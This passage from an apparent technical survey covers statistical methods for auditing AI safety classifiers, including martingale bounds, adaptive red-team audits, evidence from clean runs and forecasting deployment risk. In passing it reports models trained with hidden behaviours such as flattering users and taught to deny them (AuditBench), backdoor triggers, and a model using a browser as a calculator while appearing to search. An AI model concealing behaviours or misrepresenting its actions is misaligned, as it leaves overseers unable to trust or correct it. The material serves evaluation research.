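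The unlimited λ is a gamble, because a single miss removes the bound altogether. Other choices of λ give these 95% bounds for 500 prompts:

| Method | 0 misses | 1 miss | 5 misses | 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 1.52% | 1.78% | 2.79% | 6.61% |
| λ = 1 | 0.95% | 1.26% | 2.53% | 7.28% |
| λ = 2 | 0.69% | 1.16% | 3.01% | 9.95% |
| λ unlimited | 0.60% | None | None | None |
| Exact binomial, i.i.d. data | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.09% | 5.76% |

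An evaluator who cannot guess the number of misses can average two versions of M, because an average of supermartingales is also a supermartingale. Weighting λ = 1 and the unlimited version equally gives bounds of 0.69% for no misses and 2.75% for 5 misses. Picking the best row of the table after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee.

### Azuma-Hoeffding and Bentkus's bound

The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality is the better-known tool for dependent data. It uses only the fact that p_t − X_t has a conditional mean of zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The corresponding supermartingale is a product of the factors exp(λ(p_t − X_t) − λ²/8), and the best λ for a planned sample size n gives

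R/n ≤ S/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for the i.i.d. case. For 5 misses in 500 prompts, it gives 6.47%, compared with 2.53% from the bound above. A coarser version, which uses only that p_t − X_t lies between −1 and 1, doubles the margin from 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Both versions allow adaptive prompts, but neither is tight when misses are rare.

Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's Inequalities*, gives a bound closer to the binomial distribution. For a martingale with suitably bounded steps, the chance of a large deviation is at most e ≈ 2.72 times a binomial probability. That constant cannot be reduced below 2. An evaluator could apply the result by computing the exact binomial bound with δ/e in place of δ. The bound on the average error is then 2.4% for 5 misses in 500 prompts and 0.80% for no misses.

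The theorem does not cover an adaptive tester, because it requires the p_t to be fixed in advance. If each result is either a miss or a catch, fixed conditional probabilities make the results independent, and Hoeffding's 1956 comparison already gives 2.09% without the extra factor. Bentkus's result is more useful for graded harm scores, which can depend on the past even when their conditional means do not. Another of the theorems does not require the p_t to be fixed in advance, but it needs an advance limit on the variance of each result. Without knowledge of the tester, the only safe limit is the variance of a fair coin, and the bound is then no tighter when misses are rare.

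### Confidence sequences from betting

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each prompt, that all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator can look at the bound as often as desired and stop whenever it is low enough. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such sequences by imagining a separate betting game against every candidate rate m. Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, describe the game as a race between two horses, which for a classifier stand for a miss and a catch:

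1. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 against each m.
2. Before each prompt, the bettor places a share b of the capital on "miss" and the rest on "catch". The choice of b can depend on earlier results.
3. A miss multiplies the capital by b/m, and a catch multiplies it by (1 − b)/(1 − m).
4. The evaluator rules out m once the capital reaches 1/δ.

If every prompt has miss probability m, the expected multiplier is b + (1 − b) = 1. The capital is then a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the chance of wrongly excluding m is at most δ.

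Suppose the bettor always uses b = 1%. A catch multiplies the capital against m = 3% by 1.02, and a miss cuts it to a third. After 495 catches and 5 misses, the capital is about 100, so the evaluator rules out 3%. The capital against m = 2% is 4.8, so 2% remains possible. The upper bound is 2.51%, the same as the relative-entropy bound for a test fixed in advance at 500 prompts, even though the tester could have stopped at any time.

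This calculation assumes a constant conditional mean. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas allow an adversary to see each bet and then choose the distribution of the next result, but every such distribution must have the same mean. This leaves the adversary considerable freedom when the results are graded harm scores, but none when each result is a miss or a catch, because the mean then determines the whole distribution. Such binary results are therefore i.i.d., and the method adds only the freedom to choose when to stop.

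When p_t changes, excluding m is evidence only that at least one prompt had a miss probability below m, not that the average was below m. This is because, for bets that misses are rarer than m, the capital remains a supermartingale as long as every p_t is at least m. In *Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals for the Success Probability*, Wills, Knill and colleagues (2017) make the corresponding point about lower bounds, which in this setting cover only the largest conditional probability.

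Always keeping the lowest bound obtained so far is valid if the miss rate is constant, but the result can be far too low if the rate changes. For example, a tester might try 299 prompts that the classifier is certain to catch, then find a weakness and try 299 more that each have a 50% chance of being missed. The first 299 prompts give a bound of 1%, but the average risk over all 598 is 25%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) recommends using the current interval rather than the intersection of all the earlier ones when the rate may drift.

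The bound based on M avoids the problem because it contains the actual p_t, but it remains loose in long campaigns. With λ = 1, the bound on the average approaches 1/0.632 ≈ 1.58 times the observed miss rate as the number of prompts grows. A smaller λ brings this factor closer to 1 but loosens the bound early in the campaign. Changing λ along the way does not solve this either, because the bound then applies to a weighted average in which prompts tried under a larger λ count for more.

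Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give an explicit formula for a confidence sequence that bounds the ordinary running average of changing conditional means. Its width adapts to the variance of the results, and in their experiments it was the narrowest closed-form sequence they found for sample sizes up to about a million. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, constructs a lower bound on the same average. For results between 0 and 1, applying this bound to catches instead of misses gives an upper bound on the average miss probability. Both papers' guarantees hold at finite sample sizes. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) also covers changing means, but its guarantee is asymptotic.

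### The price of being able to stop at any time

A bound that holds at every stopping time must be looser at some sample sizes than a bound designed for that size alone. If a campaign has 500 misses in 50,000 prompts, the exact bound for a planned i.i.d. test of that size is 1.08%, while the bound based on M is 1.59% with λ = 1 and 1.11% with λ = 0.1. But for 5 misses in 500 prompts, λ = 0.1 gives 7.3% and λ = 1 gives 2.53%. A sequence that works well at both sizes must give up some tightness at each.

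Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, measures this cost for i.i.d. results. Randomized smoothing adds noise to an input many times, usually about 100,000, to estimate how reliably a classifier gives the same answer. A confidence sequence lets the evaluator stop sooner when the answer is clear. The margin of error for a planned sample of t trials is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/t). For the best confidence sequences, it is roughly proportional to

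√((ln(1/δ) + ln ln t)/t).

The additional term grows extremely slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that ln ln t is only 5.2 when t = 10⁸⁰.

One way to achieve this rate is to update the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... prompts, using a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of δ after 2^k prompts. The shares add up to 1, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. After 512 prompts, the share is δ/90. With 5 misses, the exact bound is then 3.3%, compared with 2.0% for a test whose length was fixed at 512 prompts in advance. This method has the right rate for large samples, but a well-chosen λ gives a tighter bound here.

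Wills and colleagues studied the same trade-off because physicists use test supermartingales to analyse Bell tests, experiments that rule out certain classical explanations of quantum results. Under those explanations, one trial might depend on earlier ones, so the physicists need evidence that remains valid when this happens. For Bernoulli trials, the supermartingale gave weaker evidence than the exact calculation, but the difference was much smaller than the variation from one experiment to another. Measured in standard deviations, the margin of their particular confidence interval grew like √(ln n). They expect growth like √(ln ln n) to be necessary if the interval must remain valid under every stopping rule. If n is fixed in advance, an adaptive supermartingale can keep the margin constant and still allow trials to depend on the past.

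### What the average risk describes

The average of the p_t describes only the prompts in one log. For example, the find-then-exploit tester's prompts each have a 2% chance of being missed until the first miss and an 80% chance afterwards. After 50 clean prompts, the total risk is 50 × 0.02 = 1.0, so the true average is 2%. The supermartingale bound on the total is 3.0, which bounds the average at 6.0%. This bound is correct but, like the exact bound for the same 50 prompts, it gives no information about prompt 100.

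The bound remains correct if the campaign continues. Suppose the first miss comes at prompt 76 and the next 24 prompts include 19 more. The total risk is 76 × 0.02 + 24 × 0.80 = 20.7, an average of 20.7% over the 100 prompts. With λ = 1, the upper bound on this average is 36.4%. Prompt 101 has an 80% chance of being a miss, which is higher than the bound because the average includes the 76 prompts that the tester tried before knowing about the weakness.

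A second campaign by the same tester may have a very different average risk. In 13% of campaigns, the classifier catches all 100 prompts, and the bound on the average risk is then 3.0%. This bound is correct for these campaigns, whose prompts have an average risk of 2%, but the average across all campaigns is 46%.

The average risk can also differ from the miss rate on ordinary harmful traffic. A tester might send 500 prompts in an encoding that the classifier always catches. Every p_t is then zero and the log shows no misses, even if the classifier misses 1% of the prompts from a source Q. The bound would apply to m(Q) if the tester's prompts were, on average, at least as likely to be missed as random draws from Q. Nobody can confirm this assumption from the log, because the p_t remain unobserved even after the test.

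The average of the p_t depends on what "the past" includes, even when the evaluator draws every prompt independently from Q. If the past ends before prompt t is drawn, each p_t equals m(Q). If the past also includes the text of prompt t, and the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, the result is certain before the test, so p_t is either 0 or 1. The proof allows both definitions because it requires only that the past include all the earlier results. The evaluator learns about Q under the first definition, but only about the prompts in the log under the second.

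The second definition can still be informative when the classifier's verdicts are random, as they may be if a language model samples them. Then p_t is the chance that the same prompt would get through on another attempt, if the classifier does not change. The total risk is the expected number of misses if someone sends the whole log again. After 500 clean prompts, that number is below 3.0 with 95% confidence.

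### A deterministic tester

In the extreme case, the tester and the classifier are both deterministic. An automated attacker, for example, might always choose its highest-ranked candidate, so that the same results always lead to the same next prompt. The campaign then has only one possible outcome, so every p_t is 0 or 1 and the total risk equals the number of misses.

For 5 misses in 500 prompts, the supermartingale bound on the total risk is 12.6, while the true total is 5. The bound is valid but less informative than the count. If the log contains no misses, the total risk is zero, and the upper limit of 3.0 adds no information. More prompts from the same attacker would not help, because they would only add more known verdicts.

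Random choices by the evaluator can make p_t informative again. Suppose a deterministic classifier screens a file of 10,000 harmful prompts. If a program tests them in a fixed order, each p_t is 0 or 1. If it instead picks each prompt at random from those not yet tested, p_t is the share of the remaining prompts that the classifier would miss. Finding no misses in the first 500 tests then gives evidence about the other 9,500.

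## What passing or failing an adaptive audit proves

A bound on the average risk describes the prompts in one log, but a safety team usually wants to judge the classifier itself. Zhou and colleagues get closer to this by asking whether the classifier does badly on any sizeable group of prompts. Finding one such group is enough to show that it does, so the tester is free to search for one.

### Two hypotheses

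A subgroup is any set of prompts. Its prevalence is the probability that a random draw from Q, the source of harmful prompts, belongs to it. The evaluator chooses a prevalence floor ε and a required catch rate q. A subgroup fails if its prevalence is at least ε and the classifier catches less than a fraction q of its prompts. The examples below use ε = 5% and q = 90%.

The **model's hypothesis** is that no subgroup fails. Before each prompt, the tester uses a strategy to choose a subgroup based on all earlier results, then draws a prompt from that subgroup at random. The **auditor's hypothesis** is that, within a budget of m prompts, this strategy will reach failing subgroups and keep choosing them from then on.

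The audit collects evidence against both the model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis. If it rejects the model's hypothesis, it has found a failure. If it rejects the auditor's, the classifier has passed. If it rejects neither, the audit is inconclusive.

### Finding a failure, prompt by prompt

The evidence is an e-process, a running number whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, if the hypothesis is true. The simplest version is a likelihood ratio. Before the audit, the evaluator picks a number g below q as a guess at a failing subgroup's catch rate. The e-process starts at 1. Each catch multiplies it by g/q, and each miss multiplies it by (1 − g)/(1 − q). With q = 90% and g = 60%, a catch multiplies it by 2/3 and a miss by 4.

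If the selected subgroup has a true catch rate v, the expected factor is (2/3)v + 4(1 − v). This equals 1 when v is 90% and is lower when v is higher. Under the model's hypothesis every subgroup has a catch rate of at least 90%, so the product is a supermartingale whichever subgroups the tester selects. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 1/α = 20. A short audit might run like this:

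| Prompt | Subgroup | Result | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role-play | Caught | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Other languages | Caught | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Encoded text | Missed | 4 | 1.78 |
| 4 | Encoded text | Caught | 2/3 | 1.19 |
| 5 | Encoded text | Missed | 4 | 4.74 |
| 6 | Encoded text | Missed | 4 | 18.96 |
| 7 | Encoded text | Caught | 2/3 | 12.64 |
| 8 | Encoded text | Missed | 4 | 50.57 |

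At prompt 8 the product passes 20, so the evaluator can stop, reject the hypothesis for this model, and conclude that at least one of the subgroups the tester tried has a catch rate below 90%. The test does not formally establish that encoded text is such a subgroup, or estimate its catch rate. The betting bounds had the same limitation when miss rates changed, but it is not a problem here because the hypothesis is about every subgroup.

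The guess g affects how quickly the product grows. If the classifier catches 60% of encoded prompts, as guessed, about 10 are typically enough. If it catches 80%, the subgroup still fails, but the product tends to shrink. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use a version that replaces g with an estimate from the earlier results.

A long search before the first success can also shrink the product so much that later misses don't restore it. In the find-then-exploit log, the first miss came at prompt 76, and the next 24 prompts included 19 more. Suppose all the log's prompts were random draws from large subgroups. The single product ends at 0.009 because the 75 early catches had shrunk it almost to nothing. Dividing the starting capital among products that begin at different prompts fixes this. If the product that begins at prompt k gets a share 1/(k(k + 1)), the one that begins at prompt 76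 brings the total above 20 million on its own.

### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

Suppose the budget is 40 prompts and the classifier has caught the first 30. The tester may never find a weakness, or may find one at prompt 40 and exploit it from then on. The results through prompt 39 can have the same probabilities in both cases. In the second case the auditor's hypothesis is true, so a valid test can reject it, and thereby pass the classifier, with probability at most 5%. The chance of declaring a pass before prompt 40 is therefore also at most 5% when the tester never finds a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every anytime-valid test.

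Their pass test therefore starts at prompt m and uses the same kind of product with a guess above q. With a guess of 98%, each catch multiplies the product by 1.09 and each miss divides it by 5. Reaching 20 takes 36 catches in a row, so with a budget of 40 the earliest pass comes at prompt 75.

Such a pass shows only that at least one of the subgroups selected from prompt 40 onwards does not fail. Suppose the tester uses nine prompts in ten on subgroups that the classifier always catches, and one in ten on a failing subgroup with a catch rate of 80%. The product still grows, and typically reaches 20 after about 60 prompts.

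### When a pass certifies the classifier

A pass is informative about the classifier as a whole only if the tester is good enough. Zhou and colleagues call a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failing subgroup exists, the catch rate of the subgroups it selects eventually settles below q. For such a strategy, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. If the strategy ends up selecting failing subgroups, at least one exists and the model's hypothesis is false, and consistency ensures that the strategy ends up selecting them whenever they exist.

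Random sampling combined with a steadily improving model of where the misses occur can meet this condition, as can some algorithms for finding the best of many uncertain options. A human red team working from hunches has no proof that it meets the condition. The theorem also gives no finite budget at which the two hypotheses are nearly opposites.

The evaluator can run both tests at the full 5% level, without splitting it as for a miss bound and a false-alarm bound. The two audit hypotheses can't both be true, because a strategy can't settle on failing subgroups if none exist. At most one of the two rejections can therefore be a mistake:

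| Situation | True hypothesis | Verdict that would be an error | Limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgroup fails | Model's | Failure found | 5% |
| A subgroup fails, and the strategy settles on failing subgroups | Auditor's | Passed | 5% |
| A subgroup fails, but the strategy never settles on one | Neither | None | No limit |

In the last row, a pass correctly rejects the auditor's hypothesis, so it is not an error under the theory. A weak tester can pass a bad classifier almost every time without violating any guarantee.

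### Two experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on GPQA's 448 science questions, using simulated right and wrong answers and a required accuracy of 85%. In three flawed systems, accuracy on chemistry was 25% to 40%, 50% to 75%, and 60% to 77%. In a fourth system, which had no flaw, it was 92% to 96%. All four systems were at least 85% accurate in biology and physics. The researchers ran 100 audits in each setting. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the pass test began at question 40.

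After every answer, the adaptive auditor retrained a set of small neural networks to predict where the system would do badly. It sampled from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy, or explored uncertain regions if that accuracy wasn't low enough. The e-process that combined an estimated failure rate with many starting points found the flaws most often. An auditor who already knew the weak area needed only 15 to 25 questions. Auditors that sampled evenly across subjects, or followed a plan learned in advance, often passed the flawed systems.

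The flawed area, chemistry, was large (187 of the 448 questions), so real weaknesses may be much harder to find. No method reported a failure in the sound system, but every category there met the 85% requirement, so any way of selecting questions, random or not, would have kept the false-alarm rate within its limit. The experiment therefore did not test whether questions must be drawn at random.

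The second experiment audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social needs, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Humans annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, producing 2,268 judgments. The pipeline agreed with 88% of them, but agreement by category ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold.

Across 40 audits of up to 400 judgments each, the same combined e-process was again the most powerful. Only an auditor that knew the weak categories in advance needed fewer judgments. The adaptive auditor learned from the text alone to sample the weak categories more often. The rank correlation between how often it sampled a category and the pipeline's accuracy there was −0.84. Because the pipeline did fail the standard, this experiment measured the power to detect failures but not how often an audit would wrongly fail a pipeline that met the standard.

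### Who draws the prompts

Testers who write their own prompts violate the sampling assumption. Suppose encoded requests make up 6% of harmful prompts, and the classifier catches 95% of them. The other 5% use a nested encoding that the classifier always misses, but it catches everything else in Q. No subgroup fails. But if a tester names "encoded requests" as the subgroup and writes only nested ones, the product reaches 64 after three prompts, so the test always rejects a true hypothesis.

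Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that if the tester generates the prompts, a detected failure may be rarer than ε, and an audit that finds no failures covers only the tester's skewed version of Q. A team could avoid this problem by letting the tester define the subgroup, for instance with a rule that recognizes encoded text, and having a program draw at random from the logged prompts that match it. The team could also use the log to check whether the subgroup is common enough to count.

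The prevalence floor excludes some serious failures by design. Suppose 0.4% of harmful prompts use a trick that always evades the classifier, and the classifier catches all the others. Even a subgroup at the 5% floor that contains every prompt using the trick has a catch rate of 92%. The model's hypothesis is true, yet 4,000 of every million harmful prompts get through.

The miss rate in a subgroup above the floor cannot exceed m(Q)/ε, as with the stricter overall limit that protects unlisted groups in conformal calibration. The model's hypothesis therefore holds whenever m(Q) is at most ε(1 − q), which is 0.5% here. An ordinary test can establish this with 95% confidence if 598 random draws from Q contain no misses. That result covers every subgroup above the floor and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding weaknesses. The adaptive audit is much better at quickly failing a bad classifier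 than at passing a good one.

The guarantee from Ville's inequality holds only when its premises do. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a monitor for forecasting models that assumes exchangeable data and has a 5% limit on false alarms. It raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable synthetic data, but in all 135 runs on real data streams to which nobody had added a change. They recommend pairing such methods with a control in which the hypothesis being tested is true. For a red team, this could mean running the same testers against a classifier that already meets the standard.

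### Audits in which any prompt is fair

For some questions, the auditor can choose prompts freely. In *Betting against the simulator*, Bortolato (2026) tests whether a provider serves the language model it advertises or sometimes substitutes a cheaper one. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider, generates eight replies to the same prompt with a local copy of the advertised model, and bets on which of the nine replies came from the provider. If the provider always serves the advertised model, the nine replies are exchangeable, so the bet is fair whatever the prompt.

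Compared with choosing prompts at random, favouring those on which earlier bets had won reduced the number of queries needed by up to 61%. When the local copy answered a random prompt instead of the one the auditor had sent, every run produced a false alarm. The test cannot detect a substitution on prompts the auditor never sends.

Earlier audits used e-processes for other comparisons. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's average prediction is the same for two groups of people. The test takes one prediction from each group and multiplies the capital by 1 + λd, where d is the difference between the two predictions and λ is a stake that may depend on earlier results. If the averages are equal, the expected factor is 1. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies the same betting framework to changes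 in a model's behaviour.

Stopping an audit early can save a lot of data. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González Lara, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a system stays within a mathematical limit on how much its outputs reveal about any one person. The method detects violations with a few hundred examples, while earlier methods needed 50,000.

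### When a clean result is evidence

The auditing theorem assumes a strong tester, and Zhou and colleagues leave the measurement of that strength to future work. Kaur shows what an evaluator would have to measure. Let s₁ be the probability that a procedure finds a harmful result when the system is unsafe, and s₀ the probability when the system is acceptably safe. After n independent clean trials, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

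((1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀))ⁿ.

If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. An evaluator who started with even odds would now put the probability that the system is unsafe at 10%. In units of information this is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds. Kaur's other illustrations vary the two rates:

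| Procedure | s₁ | s₀ | Clean trials | Odds multiplied by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 5 | 0.00002 | 15.85 |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| Fixed set of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

One campaign that succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones provides more evidence than five that succeed almost equally often against both. If the two success rates are equal, a clean result provides no evidence, even if both rates are high. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. The fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to match the 3.17 bits.

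To measure s₁, the evaluator needs to run the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. For a safety classifier, this could be a copy with a deliberate blind spot that the testers don't know about. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide such measurements for automated auditors in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An auditing agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the most effective tool, which used a second model to generate varied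 texts for the audited model to complete.

These success rates limit what a clean run can show. Even if the agent never raised a false suspicion about a safe model, a clean run with ordinary access would multiply the odds of a hidden behaviour by 0.645. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 39% chance of a hidden behaviour, or 30% with the best tool. False suspicions would make a clean run even weaker evidence. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on control models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but much less often on those that had learned from example conversations. An evaluator whose controls had all learned from descriptions would overrate a clean result on a model that had learned from conversations.

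The controls also need checking. If a control lacks its intended flaw, a procedure that correctly finds nothing is counted as missing it, and s₁ comes out too low. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models before using them. A model qualified if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and the 95% confidence interval for its excess over the unmodified model lay above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 qualified.

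The rate on safe systems is harder to measure, because the evaluator must first know that a system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on s₀, which gives a lower limit on the strength of the evidence.

### Sample sizes for rare harms

For a fixed set of independent prompts, s₁ and s₀ are simply two harm rates. Kaur compares an unsafe rate p with an acceptable rate of half that size. The number of clean prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/p:

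| Unsafe rate p | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a system is unsafe must fall before release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and judges releasing an unsafe system to be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The odds then have to fall to 1 in 100, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. If an audit can use at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%.

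Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful output. With 520 prompts, the clean run is the stronger evidence if the unsafe rate is above 0.133%. This supports benchmarks less than it seems to, because above 0.267% both results are evidence of safety. At those rates, an unsafe system would usually have produced more than one harmful output. One harmful output is both evidence of danger and weaker evidence than a clean run only between 0.133% and 0.267%.

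Better sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. This can estimate a harm probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate applies to one prompt, so the evaluator still has to decide which prompts to test.

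### From the test to deployment

None of these sample sizes helps if real attackers use prompts that the test source rarely produces. A clean test on Q gives no bound on the miss rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some relationship between the two sources, as Kaur's example with miss rates of 1% and 99% showed.

Kaur also found that prompts from two well-known harmful-prompt benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison is weak evidence about attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

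Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the missing link into a lower bound on error. Suppose a system behaves unsafely only on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share a of the test source and a larger share b of deployment. Let L be the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating deployment risk from n independent test draws, there is a system for which the average error is at least

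(bL/4)(1 − a)ⁿ.

With triggers at 0.01% of the test and 50% of deployment, L = 1 and 500 draws, the error is at least 11.9 percentage points. For adaptive testers, who choose their own inputs, the corresponding bound is only about 0.002 points. In that proof, the triggers are hidden at random, so on average they are as rare in deployment as in the test. To get a large bound for adaptive testers, Srivastava has to assume cryptographic triggers, which no tester could recognize in a feasible time without a secret key.

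To forecast deployment risk from test results, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, explicitly assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and differ only in number. For each test prompt, they measure the probability of a harmful reply, which can be above zero even if every sampled reply was safe. They then fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of 10. In their tests of forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt, 34% were too low. The method extrapolates a trend and does not give an upper bound.

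Developers can also check the link against real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations from an earlier model's users and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and later in the new model's real conversations. Over three releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones.

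For disallowed content, the researchers compared this simulation with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, much like a collection of successful attacks. Among the kinds of disallowed content whose real rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

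The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the simulated software differed from the real software. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues warn that their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled, which new tools or new uses could change. They add that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

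## Reusing one test set while the classifier is revised

In a red-teaming campaign, the prompts change in response to results while the classifier usually stays the same. During development, by contrast, a developer often runs the classifier on a fixed file of test prompts, revises the classifier in response to the results, and runs the new version on the same file. The exact binomial bound can then fail even if the prompts are i.i.d. draws from Q.

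Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts from Q, and it misses 50 of the 500 prompts in a random test set. The developer adds those 50 prompts to a blocklist that catches exact copies. When the same test is run again, there are no misses, and the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the miss rate. If Q rarely produces the same prompt twice, the true miss rate is still about 10%.

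The binomial bound holds only if the developer chooses the classifier without knowledge of the test prompts. The revised classifier depends on the 500 prompts, so they are no longer a random sample for testing it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the problem as a loss of independence between the classifier and the test data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of reusing test data in this way.

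### Counting the versions that could have existed

The blocklist works only because the developer can read the missed prompts. Suppose instead that an outside evaluator keeps the 500 prompts private and reports only whether each version passes, meaning it misses none of them. The developer may submit up to 20 versions.

Even this much feedback can produce a false bound. If 20 versions each have a true miss rate of 0.6% and miss unrelated kinds of prompt, each has a 4.9% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

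A union bound, the argument behind Bonferroni's correction, solves this by dividing δ by N, the number of versions that the developer might have submitted under any set of results. For a version with no misses in n prompts, the bound becomes

U = 1 − (δ/N)^(1/n) ≤ (ln(1/δ) + ln N)/n.

With at most 20 rounds of testing, the number of possible versions, N, is 20 if development stops at the first pass, because each version is reached only if all the earlier ones failed. If every pass or fail influences the next revision, there is one possible first version, two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Over 20 rounds, N is then 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million.

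| Feedback on 500 prompts | Possible versions | 95% bound for a version with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| One version, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.6% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 1.2% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the third pass | 1,350 | 2.0% |
| Pass or fail for all 20 rounds | 1,048,575 | 3.3% |
| Number of misses for all 20 rounds | about 2 × 10⁵¹ | 22% |

Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of possible versions, which adds no more than 0.14 percentage points to the bound. The bound grows much faster if the evaluator reports the number of misses, because each report then has 501 possible values.

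*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general form of this argument. If k bits describe everything the analyst has learned from the data, a guarantee that fails with probability β for a fixed analysis fails with probability at most 2ᵏβ for an adaptive one. The argument requires only that the test set influence the classifier solely through the evaluator's answers, so the developer does not have to list a million versions in advance.

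A developer could avoid reuse by splitting the 500 prompts into 20 batches of 25 and testing each version on a new batch. The developer could then read every missed prompt in the old batches. But a version with no misses in 25 prompts would have a bound of 21%, again allowing for 20 attempts.

### Releasing less information

The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues limits what an analyst can learn from a test set. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a classifier's error rate on the training data with its rate on the hidden test data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training rate, so the analyst learns only that the test rate is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the test rate with random noise added. After a preset number of these noisy answers, it stops answering.

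The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that no single test example can change the probabilities of the algorithm's answers by much. An analyst therefore cannot learn enough about individual examples to fit a classifier to them. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of them concern classifiers that have overfitted. But the constants in the theorem are very large. To answer 20 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4.5 million test examples, even if none of the questions concerns an overfitted classifier.

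The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015) designed for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so there are far fewer possible sequences of released scores than if every submission received its own score.

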